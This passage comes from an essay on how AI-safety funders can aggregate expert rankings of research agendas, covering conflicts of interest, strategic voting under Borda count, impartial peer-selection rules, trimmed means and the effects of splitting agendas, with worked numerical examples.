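Deep Funding, which funds open-source software, may go further and require interested jurors. Only about 20 people completed the whole process in its new judging software. Allan Niemerg then recommended in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that each of the 98 projects supply at least one juror before it can receive any money. He argues that this is fair and that a project's own people are likely to know it best, but these jurors would also all be competing for the same money.

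In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) measured the trade-off between reviewers' expertise and their bias at the US National Institutes of Health. Li counted reviewers as close to an applicant if they had cited the applicant's work, and judged projects by the citations they later received. Close reviewers were better at telling good projects from bad ones, but they also favoured their own area. Excluding them would have lowered the average quality of funded projects by about 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

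The benefit of expertise was therefore only slightly larger than the harm from bias, and for alignment agendas the harm could easily be larger. Li studied choices between individual projects, where detailed knowledge helps a lot. When a funder chooses between agendas, a reviewer's whole field could gain or lose funding.

### How experts can game each format

People mark down their rivals when they have something to gain. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) reviews experiments in which competitors judge each other. In one, employees gave lower grades to coworkers who were eligible for the same promotion and tended to inflate the grades of those who weren't. In another, students in an art competition marked down direct competitors when the winners had to split a prize, but not when every winner got the same prize and any number could win. Research agendas that share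 a fixed budget are more like the competition with the split prize.

The most obvious way to manipulate scores is to exaggerate. Suppose five experts score evaluations 8, 8, 7, 7 and 6, and interpretability 7, 7, 7, 6 and 8. Evaluations lead by 7.2 to 7.0 on average. The fifth expert, who works on interpretability, can change the 6 to a 1 and the 8 to a 10, which puts interpretability ahead by 7.4 to 6.2. The ends of the scale limit how far one person can move the result. Answers given as multiples have no such limit, as the Deep Funding juror's answer of 999 showed, whether or not that juror meant to manipulate the result.

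Under the Borda count, an expert can't exaggerate how good an agenda is but can bury its main rival at the bottom. Suppose three experts rank evaluations first and interpretability second, two do the reverse, and all five put oversight third and learning theory last:

| What the experts do | Evaluations | Interpretability | Oversight | Learning theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answer honestly | 13 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
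| One supporter of interpretability puts evaluations last | 11 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Everyone puts their favourite's main rival last | 9 | 6 | 10 | 5 |

One dishonest expert is enough to make interpretability win. If all five are dishonest in the same way, oversight wins, even though they all think it is worse than both evaluations and interpretability.

If experts may leave agendas unranked, they can hurt a rival agenda by omitting it. When the funder treats unranked agendas as last, this is the same as burying. When the funder counts only the comparisons that experts made, an expert who thinks evaluations are better than their own agenda can leave evaluations out, so that their own agenda has one fewer loss.

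A blank is also hard to challenge, because others can't easily contradict an expert who claims not to know enough about evaluations to rank them. Olckers and Walsh describe another experiment with a similar problem, in which people addressed letters, then counted and graded each other's work. When their reports decided who got a bonus, people undercounted their rivals' letters, but relied more on giving low marks for quality, which were less obviously dishonest than a wrong count.

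### What the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem rules out

Any reasonable rule that picks a single winner from rankings will give an expert a reason to lie in some situations. This follows from the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences* (Pini, Rossi and colleagues, 2009) restates. Suppose there are at least two experts and at least three agendas, and every agenda could win. If no expert can ever get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking, then the winner is always the same expert's first choice.

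The theorem doesn't cover every case. Experts have no reason to lie in a majority vote between only two agendas. They also have none if a funder draws one expert at random and funds that expert's favourite, because naming any other agenda can only make the result worse for that expert. Where the theorem does apply, it shows only that an expert could gain by lying in some situation, and the expert may not be able to work out which lie would succeed. The expert who buried evaluations needed to know that the race was close and that the other side wouldn't retaliate. For this reason, Olckers and Walsh suggest that complexity may help discourage manipulation.

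A bigger limitation is that the theorem concerns what experts want, while the funder is asking which agenda they believe is best. Even under a rule that nobody could game, an interpretability researcher who wants interpretability to get the money would say so, whether or not they believe it is the best agenda.

### Penalties, trimming and audits

Excluding insiders loses information, so a funder can ask them for evidence but leave their ratings out of the total. It can also calculate the result with and without their ratings and look closely at any agenda whose position changes.

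Another defence is to threaten reviewers with a penalty. Applicants for computing power from Britain's AI Research Resource review up to five rival applications. Under its *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, updated in June 2026, anyone who gives consistently poor or unsubstantiated scores will have their own application rejected.

It is hard to tell a dishonest reviewer from a harsh one. In the Volkswagen Foundation's trial, 323 applicants reviewed 140 proposals. Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues (2025) report in *Applicants as Reviewers* that differences between reviewers accounted for 20% of the variation in scores, while differences between proposals accounted for 9%. When reviewers differ this much, one of them can give consistently low scores without trying to gain from it.

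The Volkswagen Foundation ranked proposals by a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out outlying scores. In the example with five scores, dropping the highest and lowest score for each agenda gives averages of 7.3 for evaluations and 7.0 for interpretability, whether or not the fifth expert lies. Benson Marshall and colleagues think trimming helped prevent widespread gaming in the trial, though there was no untrimmed competition to compare it with. Even with trimming, an average of only 5.5 of the ten winning proposals won again when the researchers repeatedly resampled the reviews.

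Trimming the highest and lowest scores can discard the score of the only person who noticed a serious flaw. It also fails when the raters share an interest. If everyone who rates learning theory works on it, their scores can all be too high without any of them standing out. With only three raters, the minimum for a place in the 2025 survey's ranking, trimming leaves one person's score.

Audits can catch some bias that trimming misses. Olckers and Walsh describe a method for courses in which students grade each other. The instructor grades a few assignments and gives those to all the students to grade, without saying which ones they are. An alignment funder could have disinterested reviewers study a few proposals closely and add them to the set each applicant reviews. This would work less well for agendas, since there are only a few of them and no reviewer's verdict on an agenda is reliable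 enough to be a standard for judging the others.

### Rules that remove the incentive

*Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (2024) defines a selection rule as impartial if an applicant's chance of winning doesn't depend on the scores they give others. Choosing the applicants with the highest totals isn't impartial, because an applicant can overtake a rival by giving that rival a lower score. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (2016) notes that critics have raised this kind of objection to schemes that American and European funders were considering.

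A common solution is to divide applicants into pools and have each pool review another pool's applications. UKRI (2025), Britain's main public research funder, did this for a set of early-career fellowships on AI and research policy. It also avoided assigning any two applicants to review each other, and had independent moderators check the reviews.

Separate pools make the competition fully impartial only if the number of grants for each pool doesn't depend on its members' own reviews. If a funder merges the pools into one list at the end, reviewers can still help themselves by giving the other pool low scores. But if each pool gets one grant and the two best applications are in the same pool, one of them loses to a weaker application from the other pool.

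Olckers and Walsh report how large this loss can be when people nominate each other for a single prize. If people are split at random into two pools and a coin toss decides which pool the winner comes from, the winner is guaranteed on average only a quarter as many nominations as the most popular person. A better method raises this guarantee to a half, and no impartial rule can guarantee more in every case. To see why, suppose A and B are the only candidates and nominate each other. At least one of them, say A, wins no more than half the time. If A withdraws the nomination of B, A is the only person with a nomination, but an impartial rule has to leave A's chance of winning the same. This is a worst case, and impartial rules can come close to the ideal when the leading candidate has many nominations.

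A funder with a flexible budget can avoid much of this loss by setting a threshold in advance and funding every application whose score from other people is above it. The reviews applicants write then don't affect their own results. The total cost is unpredictable, though, so this wouldn't suit a funder with exactly £10 million to spend.

Impartial rules have two weaknesses that matter more for agendas than for individual projects. They remove a reason to lie but give no one a reason to answer carefully, and they are designed for people who care only about their own prize. An interpretability researcher may be pleased when any interpretability project wins, so the funder would have to separate agendas rather than people. For example, researchers in interpretability and learning theory could judge evaluations and oversight, and vice versa. But to keep researchers from influencing their own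 side's funding, the funder would have to set the split between the two sides without asking either, and that split is part of what it needed advice on.

### Splitting one agenda into two

Whoever writes the list of options can change the winner even if every expert is honest and disinterested. Suppose three experts rank learning theory above evaluations and two do the reverse. Learning theory wins the Borda count by 3 points to 2. The funder then lists deception evaluations and cyber evaluations separately, and all five experts rank them next to each other, with deception evaluations first:

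| Ranking | Learning theory | Deception evaluations | Cyber evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts: learning theory, deception, cyber | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two experts: deception, cyber, learning theory | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Deception evaluations now win by 7 points to 6, although three of the five experts still prefer learning theory. Deception evaluations gain 5 points because all five experts rank them above cyber evaluations, while learning theory gains only 3.

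Splitting an agenda into more parts can overturn a larger majority. If four of the five experts prefer learning theory, dividing evaluations into five parts that everyone ranks in the same order lets the top-ranked part win by 21 to 20. This depends on the experts agreeing about which part is best. In the example with two parts, if one expert preferred cyber to deception evaluations, the result would be a 6–6 tie.

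Kemeny's rule, by contrast, keeps learning theory first in the example, because learning theory beats each kind of evaluation by 3 to 2. Counting first choices has the opposite problem, since splitting an agenda can hurt it by dividing its supporters. Suppose five of nine experts prefer evaluations to learning theory. If evaluations are listed as one option, they win. But if the list splits evaluations by kind, and three of the five experts choose deception evaluations while two choose cyber evaluations, learning theory wins with four votes.

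Splitting an agenda can also increase its total funding when a formula turns ranks into budget shares. With rank-order centroid weights, evaluations would get 25% of the budget if ranked second of two agendas, but 39% in total if split into two agendas ranked second and third of three. A team that can influence the list therefore has a reason to present its work as several agendas. The funder can check for this by merging options that experts nearly always rank next to each other and seeing whether the result changes.

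### What the survey's categories changed

This effect doesn't change average scores, because an area's average doesn't depend on how many similar areas are on the list. O'Brien and colleagues listed nine areas in their two evaluation categories, but evaluations gained no points from this. If they had asked for complete rankings and used the Borda count, the best evaluation areas would have gained points for every evaluation area ranked below them. The effect would have been strongest if the survey had divided evaluations finely and lumped theory together, but it listed six areas under theoretical foundations alone and others under the general understanding of deep learning.

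The categories still affect how people read the results. O'Brien and colleagues emphasise that six of the top ten areas are about evaluating dangerous capabilities. If they had treated weapons, deception and cyber evaluations as one area, the figure would probably have been four, even if the experts' opinions were the same.

Splitting a broad area into narrow ones also creates more chances for a high average by luck. Suppose four narrow areas all deserve a 4, three people rate each, and individual ratings vary with a standard deviation of one point. If the errors are independent and the scale has no upper limit, the highest of the four averages will typically be about 4.6. If the four were merged into one area with 12 ratings, its average would usually be much closer to 4. The survey's limit of 5 reduces this effect, as does having the same people rate several areas.

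The list also affected who was on the panel. For every area, O'Brien and colleagues invited people who had written example papers, so dividing a field more finely would have brought in more of its researchers. Its areas would then have been more likely to get the three ratings they needed to be ranked, though the field's average ratings wouldn't necessarily have risen.

The order of the list can also affect the result. In Deep Funding's new software, jurors picked the three most valuable projects from a list sorted by estimated value, and one juror noticed that the projects at the top got disproportionate attention. Niemerg intended this, because he wanted the most data on the projects likely to receive the most money. A funder who wants to find neglected agendas would do better to shuffle the list for each expert.

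### What allowing gaps gains

The Borda count is vulnerable to splitting because it lets a third agenda affect the order of two others. Arrow's theorem shows that no reasonable rule for complete rankings avoids this, which raises the question of whether letting experts leave gaps in their rankings would help.

A funder who keeps only the comparisons on which every expert agrees respects unanimous preferences, looks at each pair of options separately and doesn't copy any one expert. But this gives every expert a veto, which makes each of them what Pini and colleagues call a "weak dictator". If that expert puts A above B, the result may leave the two incomparable but can't put B above A.

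Pini and colleagues also proved that this problem is hard to avoid. Suppose there are at least three agendas and the combined ranking must have either a clear top (one best agenda or several that tie) or a clear bottom. Then any rule that respects unanimous preferences and ranks each pair of agendas separately has at least one weak dictator. Endriss and Grandi proved the stronger result that the rule must copy a single expert when the experts' own rankings also have a clear top or bottom. A funder with one grant to give needs a clear top, so allowing gaps in the rankings doesn't exempt it from Arrow's theorem.

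Gaps are more useful when experts mostly agree and the funder can accept an incomplete answer. Pini and colleagues studied a strict majority rule, which puts A above B only if the experts who prefer A outnumber those who prefer B or leave the pair uncompared. They showed that this rule gives a consistent ranking, with no weak dictator, if the experts' rankings are similar enough. This means that each set of three agendas must include one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second or one that nobody ranks third, however the experts might fill their gaps.

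The hypothetical panel of five meets this condition. Interpretability can never come first in any set of three that includes it, nor can oversight in the remaining set. The rule therefore keeps the agreed order of evaluations, oversight and interpretability, and leaves learning theory uncompared because only two of the five experts placed it. This avoids the information lost when the same panel's answers were forced into tiers.

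Experts can still have reason to answer strategically when they are allowed to leave agendas unranked. Pini and colleagues extended the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to these incomplete rankings and to rules that can name several winners. If nobody can gain by lying and every agenda could be the sole winner, there must be an expert who always has at least one of their top choices among the winners. They add that a rule can be safe from manipulation when everyone submits a complete ranking but lose that safety when experts may leave gaps, because experts then have more ways to lie.
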